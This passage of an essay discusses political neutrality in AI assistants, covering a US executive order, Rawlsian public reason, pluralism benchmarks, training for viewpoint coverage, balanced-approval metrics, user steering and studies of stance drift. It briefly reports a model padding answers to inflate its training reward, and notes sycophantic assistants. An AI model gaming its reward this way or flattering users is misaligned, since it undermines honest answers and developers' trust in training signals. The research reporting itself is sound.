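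On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order tells US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

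The order does not regulate the private market, but agencies enforce it through federal contracts. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the principles and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays to remove the model. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

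Several of the order's complaints are public reasons, because citizens of any outlook can value accuracy and equal treatment. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures in its images, and another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people while doing so for other groups. The order's definition of neutrality is harder to defend, because the order names only one ideology and counts the incorporation of concepts such as "systemic racism" as part of it. People can use shared political values to argue either side of whether past discrimination still shapes institutions and what fair opportunity would then require, so a government that classes one side's concepts as dogma has taken a position in that argument.

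The order also differs from Rawls on disclosure. Imagine that the invented country legalizes assisted dying under strict limits, and the health ministry provides an assistant to explain the law. A patient asks why a second doctor must approve her request. The assistant replies, "Because life is sacred, and the state should make it hard to end," and a notice on the screen says that its answers follow Catholic teaching. The notice would satisfy the order's exception for judgments the user can readily see, but the answer would not meet Rawls's standard, because it doesn't give the patient a reason she could accept without being Catholic, such as that the second doctor checks that nobody is pressuring her.

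### How neutral can an assistant be?

*Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no assistant can be wholly neutral, in the sense of favouring no political viewpoint over another. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject. A middle position, such as strict limits in the invented country, is still a position, and silence tends to help the side that is already stronger. No one can fully verify neutrality either, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. Models also learn from slanted data and human raters, and a model that is balanced on average can still give a lopsided answer in a particular chat.

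Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and describe eight ways developers can still approximate it. Some apply to a single answer, where an assistant might refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable views or label a bias. Others apply to a whole system or to the variety of systems on the market. Each has drawbacks. In their comparison, refusal is safe, clear and fair but unhelpful, and it takes control away from the user. Presenting all reasonable views is useful and fair but can be unclear and less safe.

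One of the eight resembles the test for drift. Write K and L for background information about two users. A system has *uniform neutrality* if

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

so that the same question gets much the same answer whoever asks. The list also includes *reflective neutrality*, which gives each user a model that shares the user's bias. Fisher and colleagues rate this as unfair to the different viewpoints, though good for user control. It could produce a perfectly even balance across the country while the citizen and her neighbour each heard only agreement. (Whether people on both sides approve of an answer is another possible measure of neutrality, and a more demanding one.)

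The impossibility argument is sound against a developer who claims to have no values. It is weaker against Rawls, who openly favoured equal liberty and toleration. He wanted a state that doesn't set out to promote one religion or philosophy over another, and a state can meet that standard without being neutral about whether minorities may vote.

If an assistant must have some values, someone has to choose them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true morality and build it into machines. One approach he considers is Rawls's *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same political principles for reasons drawn from their own differing doctrines. His leading candidate for such principles is human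 rights.

Polling can't produce this kind of consensus. Rawls rejected surveying existing doctrines and striking a balance between them, since a compromise among whoever happens to be powerful gives no one else a reason to accept it. Gabriel similarly warns that an AI system cannot become ethical just by learning from what people already choose, because people can be wrong.

People in the invented country have no overlapping consensus on assisted dying, but they might have one on how an assistant should discuss it. They might agree, for example, on the rule "Make the best case for each side and leave the verdict to the user." The citizen could support it because she thinks faith must be free, and her neighbour because he values thinking for oneself. Philosophers disagree about whether such different reasons are enough to justify a rule or whether people need to share the same ones. Either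 way, if both supported the rule, they could accept the same assistant without agreeing about assisted dying.

### Two meanings of "reasonable"

That rule doesn't settle which sides deserve to have their best case presented. Fisher and colleagues connect showing all reasonable views to both Rawls and Sorensen and colleagues' design for presenting a range of answers, and add that Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague. He left its application open, but the core of his definition is clear. He judged people and their doctrines by whether they will live with others on fair terms, whereas Sorensen and colleagues judge answers by their evidence or popular support.

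These definitions can give opposite results. Suppose that 20% of the invented country wants only members of the majority church to vote in a referendum on assisted dying. Their view clears even a 15% minimum of support, so it enters the range-presenting assistant's window. It fails Rawls's standard, however, because nobody can expect the excluded citizens, as equals, to accept it. Now suppose that 2% would leave the law to each region. Their view misses a 5% minimum, even though it would not require anyone to accept a lower standing than anyone else. Evidence may not qualify it for inclusion either, because it mainly concerns who should decide.

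Rawls's definition suits an assistant better when the question is which laws citizens could fairly impose on one another, but developers shouldn't adopt all of his theory. He required an acceptable view of justice to guarantee everyone adequate means to use their freedoms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Rawls notes that this rules out libertarianism like Robert Nozick's. An assistant that applied this requirement would treat a familiar position in many parliaments as unacceptable.

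It is hard to decide how far to idealize the people to whom a law must be justifiable. Including everyone as they are lets bigots veto a ban on discrimination, but including only model citizens leaves out most real people, which undermines the claim to justify laws to them. A developer can limit this problem by adopting only the narrow core of Rawls's standard, which excludes proposals to deny other people equal basic liberties.

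The assistant can still report an excluded view, explain why people hold it and answer questions about it. Rawls gave people with unreasonable doctrines the same protection under the principles of toleration as everyone else. A citizen also has good reason to know that a fifth of her fellow citizens would take away her neighbour's vote. But the assistant shouldn't list church-only voting beside strict limits and full legalization as one more fair option.

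### Two more tests

Public reason adds two tests to the four from deliberative democracy.

**Shareable reasons.** When a user wants to justify a law to other citizens, the assistant should distinguish reasons that depend on a religion or philosophy from reasons that others could accept, and do so equally well for both sides. It fails if it treats a secular doctrine as common ground, as in "Setting religion aside, this is simply a matter of personal autonomy." It also fails if it withholds religious reasons from someone who wants to explore them.

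An assistant can produce a respectable public argument for almost any conclusion in seconds, which makes it easier for the citizen to appear to satisfy the proviso with reasons she doesn't believe. Rawls required sincerity, so a good assistant would offer her several public arguments and ask which she finds convincing, and whether that argument alone would be enough for her to support the ban. If none would be enough, the assistant should not help her pretend otherwise.

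Rawls also allowed *conjecture*, his term for arguing from someone else's beliefs, as long as people say openly that they are not asserting those beliefs. An assistant may therefore show a Catholic user how her faith could support religious liberty for others. It should tell her that it is reasoning from Catholic premises and why, so that she can correct any it has misread.

Every assistant treats some views as outside the range of fair options. This boundary is fair if the assistant draws the line at proposals that deny other citizens equal basic liberties and applies it to every camp, and if the developer publishes the rule. The assistant should not exclude a view just because it is religious, unpopular or unfamiliar.

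Testers can check this by swapping the groups. They might ask one copy of the assistant whether only church members should vote on assisted dying, and another whether only non-believers should. If it condemns one proposal and describes the other as "a perspective some people hold", the boundary protects only one side. Matching answers don't show that the boundary is in the right place, however, since an assistant could be equally lenient toward both proposals. So testers also need to ask whether the people who would lose their vote could accept the assistant's reasons.

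## The case for showing the range of views

A citizen who opposes assisted dying may ask an assistant whether it should be legal without asking for the opposing arguments. An assistant that presents the range of views gives her those arguments anyway, which is the main case for the design. People who feel sure of a view have little reason to request a good argument against it, so an assistant that waits for the request will mostly show opposing arguments to people who are already curious. Sorensen and colleagues argued similarly in an early version of *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) that seeing several judgments at once encourages people to deliberate rather than make snap judgments.

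Her neighbour can type the same question and get the same answer. When they meet, each knows which considerations the other has read, so they can start by discussing whether safeguards protect frail patients instead of wondering how anyone could hold the other's view. An assistant can in this way come close to giving people the shared reading that a newspaper page gives thousands. The answer also shows both of them the option of strict limits, which they may not have considered because only a tenth of the country favours it. Meta-consensus depends on this kind of shared knowledge of the considerations and options.

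A third argument concerns the developer's power. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) points out that no product designer can work out the right stance on every issue in every country. He cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar in which language models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to when asked in Armenian and in Azerbaijani. An assistant that sets out both claims can give everyone the same answer without deciding which country is right.

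Stray rejects the idea of training a model until it no longer shifts anyone's vote, because such a model would have to hide any fact that might change a user's mind. An assistant that presents the range of views may well change a citizen's mind, but it does so with arguments that she can compare with competing ones.

### Where the definition falls short of the tests

The design does best on exposure, provided the assistant argues each case well. The formal definition is too weak on reason-giving. It requires the assistant to give every reasonable answer to a question, but not the reasons for them, so "Some say yes, some say no, and some say only under strict limits" would satisfy it.

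Answerability is a subtler problem. An assistant that attributes every claim to somebody else commits itself only to claims about public opinion. "Many people believe that safeguards protect the frail" can be true even if the safeguards don't work, so the assistant can stand by that sentence without defending the safeguards to a user who challenges them. To pass the test of answerability, it has to give its own assessment of the evidence when she asks.

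The common stock of reasons helps citizens return to discussion with one another, but a citizen who gets a thorough answer might also decide that she doesn't need to talk to her neighbour. The design also doesn't ensure that an assistant passes the two tests from public reason. It doesn't separate shareable reasons from religious or philosophical ones, and the developer has to add the rule about equal basic liberties separately.

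### Measuring coverage

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the definition into a score. The coverage of model M's answer to question x is the fraction of the viewpoints in the window W(x) that it represents:

Coverage(M, x) = (viewpoints in W(x) that M(x) covers) / (all viewpoints in W(x))

A model's *OvertonScore* is its average coverage over all the questions, with a maximum of 1. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the share of people who hold it.

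The people who hold a viewpoint decide whether an answer covers it. The team recruited 1,209 Americans who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions, 15 of them political and 45 about matters such as family, work and religion. For each question, participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4, meaning "mostly represented".

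Grouping people by their votes means that researchers don't have to sort the views into groups themselves or use a language model to do it. The groups were fairly coherent. Participants agreed in 85% of their votes on statements from their own group, compared with 49% of their votes on statements from outside it.

On whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights, the votes produced six viewpoints. Suppose an answer represents only the view that stricter laws would reduce violence, which 61% of participants held, and a mixed position held by 5%. Its coverage is 2/6, or about 0.33, and its weighted coverage is 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores. The other seven models scored zero, so even the majority did not feel mostly represented by their answers. These models probably did include the case for stricter laws, but made it too weakly or hedged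 it too much for its supporters to recognize it as their own.

Across all 60 questions, the eight models scored between about 0.35 and 0.41. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the models covered it, the score was still only 0.69. On the political questions alone, individual models scored between 0.22 and 0.36. The ranking depended heavily on the subject. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others.

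The appendix adds scores for three later models on the political questions only. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, all below o4-mini's 0.36. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced these scores by predicting how each participant would have rated the new answers. In an earlier check, its predictions ranked the original eight models much as people had (a correlation of 0.88), though it overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.10.

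Automated judges need such checks on contested questions. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) found that models that gave fairly neutral answers to divisive questions tended to take a side when judging other answers, even though they could declare a tie. Gemini's task was easier because it was given what each participant had written and how they had rated other answers to the same question.

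The human scores have limits too. About 60 people answered each question, so the 5% with a mixed position on guns were about three people, and some "viewpoints" on other questions belonged to a single person. On a question about Russia as an ally, five models covered half the viewpoints, but three of them covered only 7% of the participants and the other two covered 86%. The score weighted by number of participants is therefore worth reading alongside the unweighted one. A perfect score may also be impossible, because an answer that divides its space among nine viewpoints could leave all nine groups feeling only partly represented.

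### Training for coverage

Developers can train a model to cover more views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used social situations, each with at least five distinct perspectives, to train models to write a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. A program compared the list with the reference perspectives and allowed each reference only one match, so a model was not rewarded twice for the same idea. The reward depended mainly on the share of references the model matched, with a smaller bonus for perspectives that differed from one another.

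Without that bonus, the answers kept getting longer during training because the model padded them to get more matches. Adding the bonus made their length level off without reducing coverage.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic used their own test to measure how often an eight-billion-parameter model's answers passed a threshold for matching the references. Training raised the share that passed from about 17% to 78%. The much larger GPT-5.4 reached 52% with explicit instructions to present several perspectives. On an adapted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, graded by an automated judge, the trained model lost this advantage, scoring 0.43 to GPT-5.4's 0.44. Training still helped the small model, which scored 0.34 when it was given instructions instead.

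A language model wrote the reference perspectives, although people later reviewed them. This kind of training may therefore teach one model to reproduce another model's account of what people think. A developer could reduce that risk by using statements that people wrote, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did.

### Approval from both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, object that the OvertonScore improves whenever an answer includes another perspective, even if the addition annoys other readers or makes the answer tiresome. They would judge an answer by how much people on opposing sides approve of it. This resembles Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which the parties to a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views fairly, even if they still disagree with one another.

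Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. Among the answers on the frontier, the neutral one is the one that minimizes

|s₁ − s₂|

Stray and colleagues call this the point of *maximum equal approval*. The table applies the idea to five possible answers about assisted dying, with invented approval scores. The viewpoints considered for coverage are full legalization, a ban and strict limits.

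| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case for legalization | 0.75 | 0.47 | 1/3 |
| A case against it | 0.47 | 0.75 | 1/3 |
| Two short cases, for and against | 0.69 | 0.68 | 2/3 |
| Three long cases, including strict limits | 0.62 | 0.60 | 3/3 |
| "Thoughtful people disagree" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last answer pleases both sides equally, but it isn't on the frontier because both sides prefer the two short cases. The one-sided answers are on the frontier because each pleases its own side more than any other answer does, but their approval is lopsided. The two short cases therefore score best on approval, while the three long cases score best on coverage.

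The team tested the idea on 20 American controversies, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. They took 200 questions from Reddit, some neutral and some angry, and collected the default answers of five models. They also had GPT-5.4 write a case for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short paragraph for each side and a closing remark on the trade-offs. Then 7,434 Americans each rated four answers without knowing which model had written them.

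The balanced answers had average approval of 0.68 from the more conservative side of each issue and 0.69 from the more liberal side, well within the 5% gap the team reports. People preferred answers that argued their own side, but their approval of balanced answers was less than 10% lower on average. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of them. The two sides also approved of Grok's default answers about equally, at 0.60 and 0.61, but those answers were on the frontier for only one issue.

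This is encouraging for a developer who fears that balance will drive users away. But the approval was mild. The score of 0.68 is a little below 0.75, which on the study's scale means "agree" that one approves of the answer, while 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree". Stray and colleagues also see equal approval as fulfilling Habermas's idea of participation on an equal footing, but this is a limited version of that idea because the participants rated a text on their own and never replied to one another.

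### Feeling represented and meeting an argument

In the assisted-dying table, coverage reveals the missing view better than approval does. People who want strict limits would probably say yes if a survey asked them whether assisted dying should be legal, so they would count as one in seven of its supporters. If they rated the two short cases at 0.30 and the other supporters rated them at 0.76, the supporters' average would still be 0.69. An assistant that optimized approval could therefore leave out the most likely compromise with little effect on its score.

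Approval is the better guide to whether people will read the answer and trust its source. Readers can also use it to object to any part of an answer, whereas the OvertonScore measures only whether they feel represented.

Neither measure shows whether the citizen met a good argument against her own view. The OvertonScore provides some evidence, because her neighbour's rating indicates whether the answer made his case in a form he accepts. But people can feel represented by a sentence that names their view without defending it. He might give a 4 to "Some religious people consider assisted dying an act of mercy", even though it offers her no argument to consider.

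People can approve of an answer less because it includes an opposing argument. Conservatives' approval on abortion was 26% lower for balanced answers than for answers on their own side, and liberals' approval on shifting police funding to social services was 14% lower. The team attributes these large drops to people's disapproval of including the other side at all. By the exposure test, the balanced answers may have been what those readers most needed.

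The worry is that training for approval would produce gentle arguments that nobody minds. Stray and colleagues instead expect the answers with the most approval to contain the strongest fair arguments for both sides, because each side will mark down an answer that makes their own case badly or the other side's case deceptively. We can't tell from the study which is right, because it didn't compare strong and weak versions of the same case.

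In their comments, 66% of participants who liked a balanced answer praised its balance, while 9% mentioned considerations that were new to them. People don't list everything they learned in a comment box, but these comments suggest that they noticed fairness first. A better survey would ask supporters of a view whether the answer made their case as they would, and ask opponents which of those arguments they found hardest to answer.

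### False balance

An assistant that presents a range of views risks false balance when the evidence clearly favours one side. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of slanted reporting, cites a finding by Barrera and colleagues that repeating a false claim can sway an audience even when a fact-check accompanies it. The OvertonScore does not prevent this, because a group that shares a false belief counts as a viewpoint, and an answer gains coverage by satisfying that group.

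Stray and colleagues reply that they chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, over questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They add that most political disputes mix the two, that readers will object to misleading arguments, and that a faction shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. In a 2025 essay, Stray argues that an assistant's handling of plain facts should depend more on context. It needn't hedge every time someone mentions the shape of the earth, but if the user believes the earth is flat, or a policy depends on it, the assistant should present the flat-earth case and let it fail on the merits.

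Their reply works if the assistant separates facts from values within an answer. It should report what the evidence shows about whether frail patients feel pressured, whichever side that helps, and give each side's best case on how much risk is acceptable. Readers may still complain of false balance. One participant who received a balanced answer about school vouchers insisted that the question had no second side, although vouchers are plainly a dispute about values. Such complaints were rare. People disliked 4% of the balanced answers, and about a tenth of those objections mentioned false balance.

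### A list is not an argument

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* includes a further criticism from Sarah Stein Lubrano, who rejects the assumption that setting two sides against each other will naturally bring out the truth. A citizen can read three tidy paragraphs and leave with the same opinion, having done no reasoning.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) suggests that covering both sides can be a formality for models too. When models explained their recommendations in difficult medical cases, they scored 0.86 on average for discussing values on both sides and 0.61 for giving them even emphasis. Their recommendations stayed highly consistent. There may be good reasons to reach the same verdict every time, but mentioning competing values doesn't show that those values could have changed the outcome.

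A political assistant can go beyond a list without giving a verdict. After the cases for and against assisted dying, for instance, it might write:

> Both sides want to protect frail patients. They disagree about whether two doctors can detect pressure from relatives, and experience in other countries can help settle that. They also disagree about how much risk to accept for the sake of people who want this choice, which no study can settle.

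This is closer to meta-consensus than a list is, and it gives her a question to ask her neighbour, but it takes skill to write. In the study by Stray and colleagues, people who disliked an answer complained of poor clarity or coherence 20% of the time when it was balanced and 10% of the time when it was a model's default.

### Whose window, and when?

A window that follows current opinion could also keep opinion from changing. Almost nobody supports a new idea at first, so an assistant that requires 5% support will leave it out, and the idea may then be less likely to reach 5%. Poole-Dayan and colleagues say that benchmarks must keep up as public discussion changes, but an updated benchmark still follows the public, often after a delay.

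The choice of sides raises the same difficulty for maximum equal approval. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule from the theory of fair representation. If an answer has room for k positions in a population of n people, every like-minded group of at least n/k people should have its position included. In the invented country, three positions would guarantee a place only to groups of a third or more, so even the opponents, at 30%, could be left out. Four would guarantee them a place, but strict limits would need ten. Once a side is included, however, its approval counts as much as any other side's, whatever its size.

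Researchers could find new ideas sooner by looking beyond surveys. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, a benchmark that takes its viewpoints from natural crowd discussions. An assistant can also include an idea because the argument for it is strong, and say that few people hold it yet.

The range of views depends on location as well as time. Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies of this design that met their criteria, and none measured the range of views separately by country or social group. A developer who relied on Poole-Dayan and colleagues' data would give a user in Poland or Kenya the American range of opinion.

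### How long can an answer be?

The political questions in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study had about ten viewpoints on average, and one about firing government workers had 19. The 150-word limit on answers in Stray and colleagues' study would leave fewer than eight words for each of the 19, too few to give a reason that a neighbour would accept as his own.

Many of those viewpoints overlap, as the 49% agreement between groups suggests, so an assistant can often combine them. It can also begin with the main cases and one serious compromise, name the other positions briefly, and offer to explain them. But only the people who ask will see those explanations.

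## The case for letting users steer

A Catholic may have decided long ago to look to her church for moral guidance. When she faces a new case, such as assisted dying, she may ask an assistant what the church teaches about it. A summary of national opinion wouldn't answer her question. A user-steered assistant tells her the church's teaching and leaves it to her whether to look further.

Not every wish deserves the same respect, though. In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of preference when discussing the systems that choose what people see online. A person's *revealed* preferences are the choices she makes among the options she happens to notice. Her *considered* preferences are the choices she would make with good information, more options and enough self-control. Feeds that learn from clicks follow revealed preferences,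 so people who dislike angry online debate can keep getting more of it.

Language models can instead take instructions in ordinary words. The citizen might write, "Give me the Catholic case, but tell me where the evidence goes against it," and ask for something else next week. Lazar and colleagues want such a system to let her inspect and correct its record of her preferences. By this standard, the assistant has more reason to respect a typed request than a preference it inferred from old chats. The request is still only evidence of what she would want on reflection, since someone who has just lost an argument might ask in anger for something she would later regret.

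Steering also helps people who can't easily put their view into words. Delacroix's *Designing with Uncertainty* quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote that people "feel more than they can say, and grasp more than they can explain". The home carer who supports legalization is in this position when she argues with a lawyer. A balanced answer gives both of them the same arguments, which the lawyer will use better. If the carer can write, "Start from what I saw last winter and help me work out what it shows," the assistant works on the argument that only she can make.

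A balanced answer also depends on who decides what counts as balanced. Lazar and colleagues complain that a few firms already control the attention of billions of people. A single default answer about assisted dying would extend that control to how those people see the dispute. A developer might picture the dispute as secular liberals against bishops and overlook the believers who support legalization. One of those believers can correct the omission for herself if she can tell the assistant to start from her tradition.

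This protection is only partial while the same company trains the model and decides both which outlooks it may adopt and what a "Catholic" one sounds like. Lazar and colleagues propose a stronger remedy, in which openly released models and cheaper computing, they expect, will let individuals, research labs and small companies run their own personal systems outside the large platforms.

### Spaces of one's own

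The best political argument for letting users steer comes from the American philosopher Nancy Fraser, who was writing in 1990 about public debate. Habermas had described a single public in which everyone debates together. Fraser replied that marginal groups enter such a debate at a disadvantage, often without words for what has happened to them, and that they first need forums of their own, which she called *subaltern counterpublics*. In a passage that Delacroix quotes, Fraser describes these forums both as "spaces of withdrawal and regroupment" and as training grounds for campaigns aimed at wider publics. Her main example was the feminist movement, in which women worked out terms such as "sexual harassment" among themselves and then introduced them to the wider public.

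Suppose that some disabled citizens in the invented country oppose legalization because they think doctors underrate lives like theirs. They make up 2% of the population, so an assistant that presents the range of views, with a 5% minimum for each, would group them under "opponents" with people who argue that life belongs to God. An assistant they can steer would help them develop their own argument and find its weak points before they have to defend it on television.

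Churches, unions and civic associations used to give people somewhere to try out half-formed thoughts. Delacroix argues that their decline has left a gap between private intuition and public argument, and that social media have widened it by rewarding certainty. She proposes building some language-model interfaces as *transitional conversational spaces*, an idea she adapts from the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott. A citizen could type, "Something about this law bothers me and I can't say what." The assistant would help her try several ways of putting it. It would avoid what Delacroix calls premature formalization, which here would mean handing her a finished position against the law.

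Delacroix also distinguishes *epistemic* uncertainty, which more information could resolve, from *hermeneutic* uncertainty, which remains when people can legitimately interpret the same situation differently. Whether two doctors can detect pressure from relatives is an epistemic question. But suppose a daughter is exhausted, her mother notices, and the mother asks to die. A confidence score can't express the uncertainty about whether that counts as pressure, and an assistant that treats the answer as a missing fact will push the citizen towards a verdict too early.

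For such cases, Delacroix suggests *ensemble interfaces*, which show several models' answers side by side without combining them. Designers would train the models on different data, perhaps chosen to reflect different values. Users could then see that each answer depends on choices somebody made. This borrows from the range-presenting design, but a separate model gives a full-length answer from each outlook.

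Delacroix only partly supports user steering, however. She considers individual personalization insufficient for ethical questions, because people work out together how a system should express moral doubt. She wants communities to be able to experiment with their assistants and govern the settings collectively, which is closer to Fraser's idea than a private chat is. A disability group that adjusts a shared assistant will argue about the adjustments, whereas a member who talks to her own assistant at home can withdraw there but has no one to regroup with.

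### When like-minded people talk

Cass Sunstein wanted the US Supreme Court to leave assisted dying to public debate, but he has also criticised debate among people who already agree. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), he drew on decades of experiments to argue that a group whose members lean one way usually takes a more extreme position in the same direction after discussion. He gave two main explanations. Members mostly hear new arguments for the side they already favour, and they shift their positions to be viewed favourably by the rest of the group.

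The effect of one-sided arguments also applies to a chat with an assistant. Suppose the citizen knows four arguments against legalization and two for it, and gives each the same weight. She asks for more arguments on her side and gets four. The share of arguments that support her has risen from 67% to 80%, though all of them may be sound. Four good arguments from the other side would have lowered it to 40%. The wish for approval applies less clearly, since she has no standing to lose with a machine, though a flattering assistant may have some of the same effect. Sunstein studied groups of people, so applying his findings to assistants is an inference. Experiments have begun to test how sycophantic assistants affect their users.

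Fraser and Sunstein disagree less than they seem to. Sunstein granted that separate discussion can develop views that would be silenced in general debate, and Fraser valued counterpublics because their members return to debate with the wider public. Defending one-sided talk as part of a larger deliberative system also depends on people meeting the other side somewhere.

Steered assistants could make that meeting harder. Members of a campaign at least read the same leaflets and know that their opponents read others. If the citizen and her neighbour each have a private account of the issue, neither can tell what the other has been told. Similar fears have proved exaggerated before. Delacroix cites research by Bruns and by Guess and colleagues that found people see more political variety online than the phrase "filter bubble" implies. But that research covered systems that select from existing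 material, whereas an assistant writes each person a new account that nobody else may ever see.

### Asking for the other side

Users can also steer towards people they disagree with. Suppose the citizen writes, "Answer as a religious supporter of legalization would, and argue with me." A good reply might begin:

> I believe life is a gift too. But we already let a dying woman refuse a ventilator, and nobody says she has thrown the gift back. You accept that God leaves her that choice. Why does that choice end when she is in pain and there is no machine to switch off?

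She can answer that the disease kills a patient who refuses a ventilator, whereas the doctor kills a patient who is given a lethal drug. The assistant can then ask whether that difference matters to a patient who wants to die either way. This use of steering exposes her to the argument better than a neutral list, which would have given her only a sentence about mercy. The assistant responds to her own beliefs, and she has to deal with its reply to her objection.

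The gain from steering can be larger for someone in the majority. If an answer gave each side space in proportion to its public support, the case against legalization would get less than a third. A supporter of legalization who asks for that case gets a whole answer about it.

This works only if the assistant portrays the opponent faithfully. The model that answered "no" for every Catholic, when real Catholics were evenly split, would give her a caricature to argue against, and defeating it would make her more confident in her own view. Her neighbour is the right judge of the portrayal, as he was of the range-presenting assistant's summary. Rawls's condition on conjecture also requires the assistant to make clear that it is arguing from beliefs it isn't asserting.

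The larger difficulty is that the user has to ask for other views, and people who are sure of themselves seldom do. This was the main argument for showing everyone the range of views. A developer can combine the two designs by having the assistant first give a short answer that presents the range, then offer to argue for any of the positions, starting with one the user has not defended. The user can decline the offer.

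### Two uses, six tests

Steering does well or badly on the tests depending on where the user points it.

| Test | Steered to the user's own side | Steered to an opponent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Fails, unless she meets the other side elsewhere | Passes, if the opponent would accept the case as his own |
| Reason-giving | Full reasons for one position | Full reasons, and a chance to find where the two sides part |
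| Answerability | Weak, if the assistant never steps out of the role | The same risk, but she has a motive to press |
| Return to other citizens | Prepares her to speak, or to stay among friends | Gives her questions for her neighbour, or a substitute for him |
| Shareable reasons | Needs a further request | Shows her which of her reasons he can't accept |
| Fair boundary | Depends on the outlooks the developer allows | The same |

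Answerability needs the most care, because an assistant that speaks for an outlook can always avoid defending a claim by adding "on this view". Suppose it has told the citizen that legalization abroad led to a wave of people being pressured into dying, and she asks for the evidence. If the evidence is poor, the assistant has to drop the role and tell her, even though she asked for advocacy, just as a lawyer who argues for one side still may not invent a witness. Telling her also protects her politically, because her neighbour will check the claims she repeats.

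When the citizen moves from exploring her faith to writing to her member of parliament, the assistant has to notice the change and ask her whether she now wants reasons that other citizens could accept.

Deciding which positions to allow is harder when users steer the assistant than when it presents a range of views, because a user may ask for a position that no fair list would include, such as letting only church members vote. The assistant can explain how supporters argue for that position, but it should add what the excluded citizens could reply.

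### Drift that nobody requested

All of this assumes that the user did the steering. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested how far an assistant's stance moves when the user hasn't asked it to. The paper's dataset, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The researchers put its questions to seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and three closed ones.

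The first test changed only the vocabulary of the questions. One version might mention "undocumented migrants" and the other "illegal immigrants", while both asked about the same policy. The models chose from a five-point scale in some trials and wrote freely in others, and three AI judges scored the free text. The change of term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed models.

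These averages combine very different rates. The open-weight models reversed in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs but 9.8% of free-text pairs, and the free-text figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which judge scored the answers. Among the closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never exceeded 0.9%, so drift on this scale is evidently avoidable, at least on a questionnaire.

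Loaded terms carry claims, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge, so the paired questions were not perfectly equivalent. In the assisted-dying debate, for example, one user may write "assisted dying" and another "assisted suicide". An assistant could reasonably adopt the user's term or mention that the other side rejects it. But the user's choice of term is a poor reason for the assistant to change its view of the law.

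The models' answers shifted more when the question contained a political assumption. On average, questions with opposite assumptions produced answers 1.14 points apart on the five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for questions with opposite terms. Changing the assumption altered more than a word or two, so some of the gap may reflect models addressing the claim itself.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also gave the models short biographies of invented users while keeping the question fixed. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect on the answers, but stated ideology had a large one. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points among the open-weight models tested, by 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and by 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Neighbouring options on the scale are one point apart, so even the smaller gaps are more than half that distance.

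Terms and assumptions from the side that liberal biographies also favoured moved answers 0.74 points from the baseline, while those from the opposing side moved them 0.23. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of the biography prompts and failed to answer more often when the user was conservative, so the team left it out of the ideology comparison.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues showed that two people can get different accounts of the same issue from a model, but they did not measure whether those accounts change either person's mind. Each trial was also a single exchange with the user's biography written out, whereas a commercial assistant collects information about a user over months.

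Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) came closer to that situation in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* by using the ChatGPT app. They created one persona with typical Republican opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, and another with typical Democratic ones, without naming a party. They gave ChatGPT these opinions through either its memory or the settings page where users describe themselves. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats.

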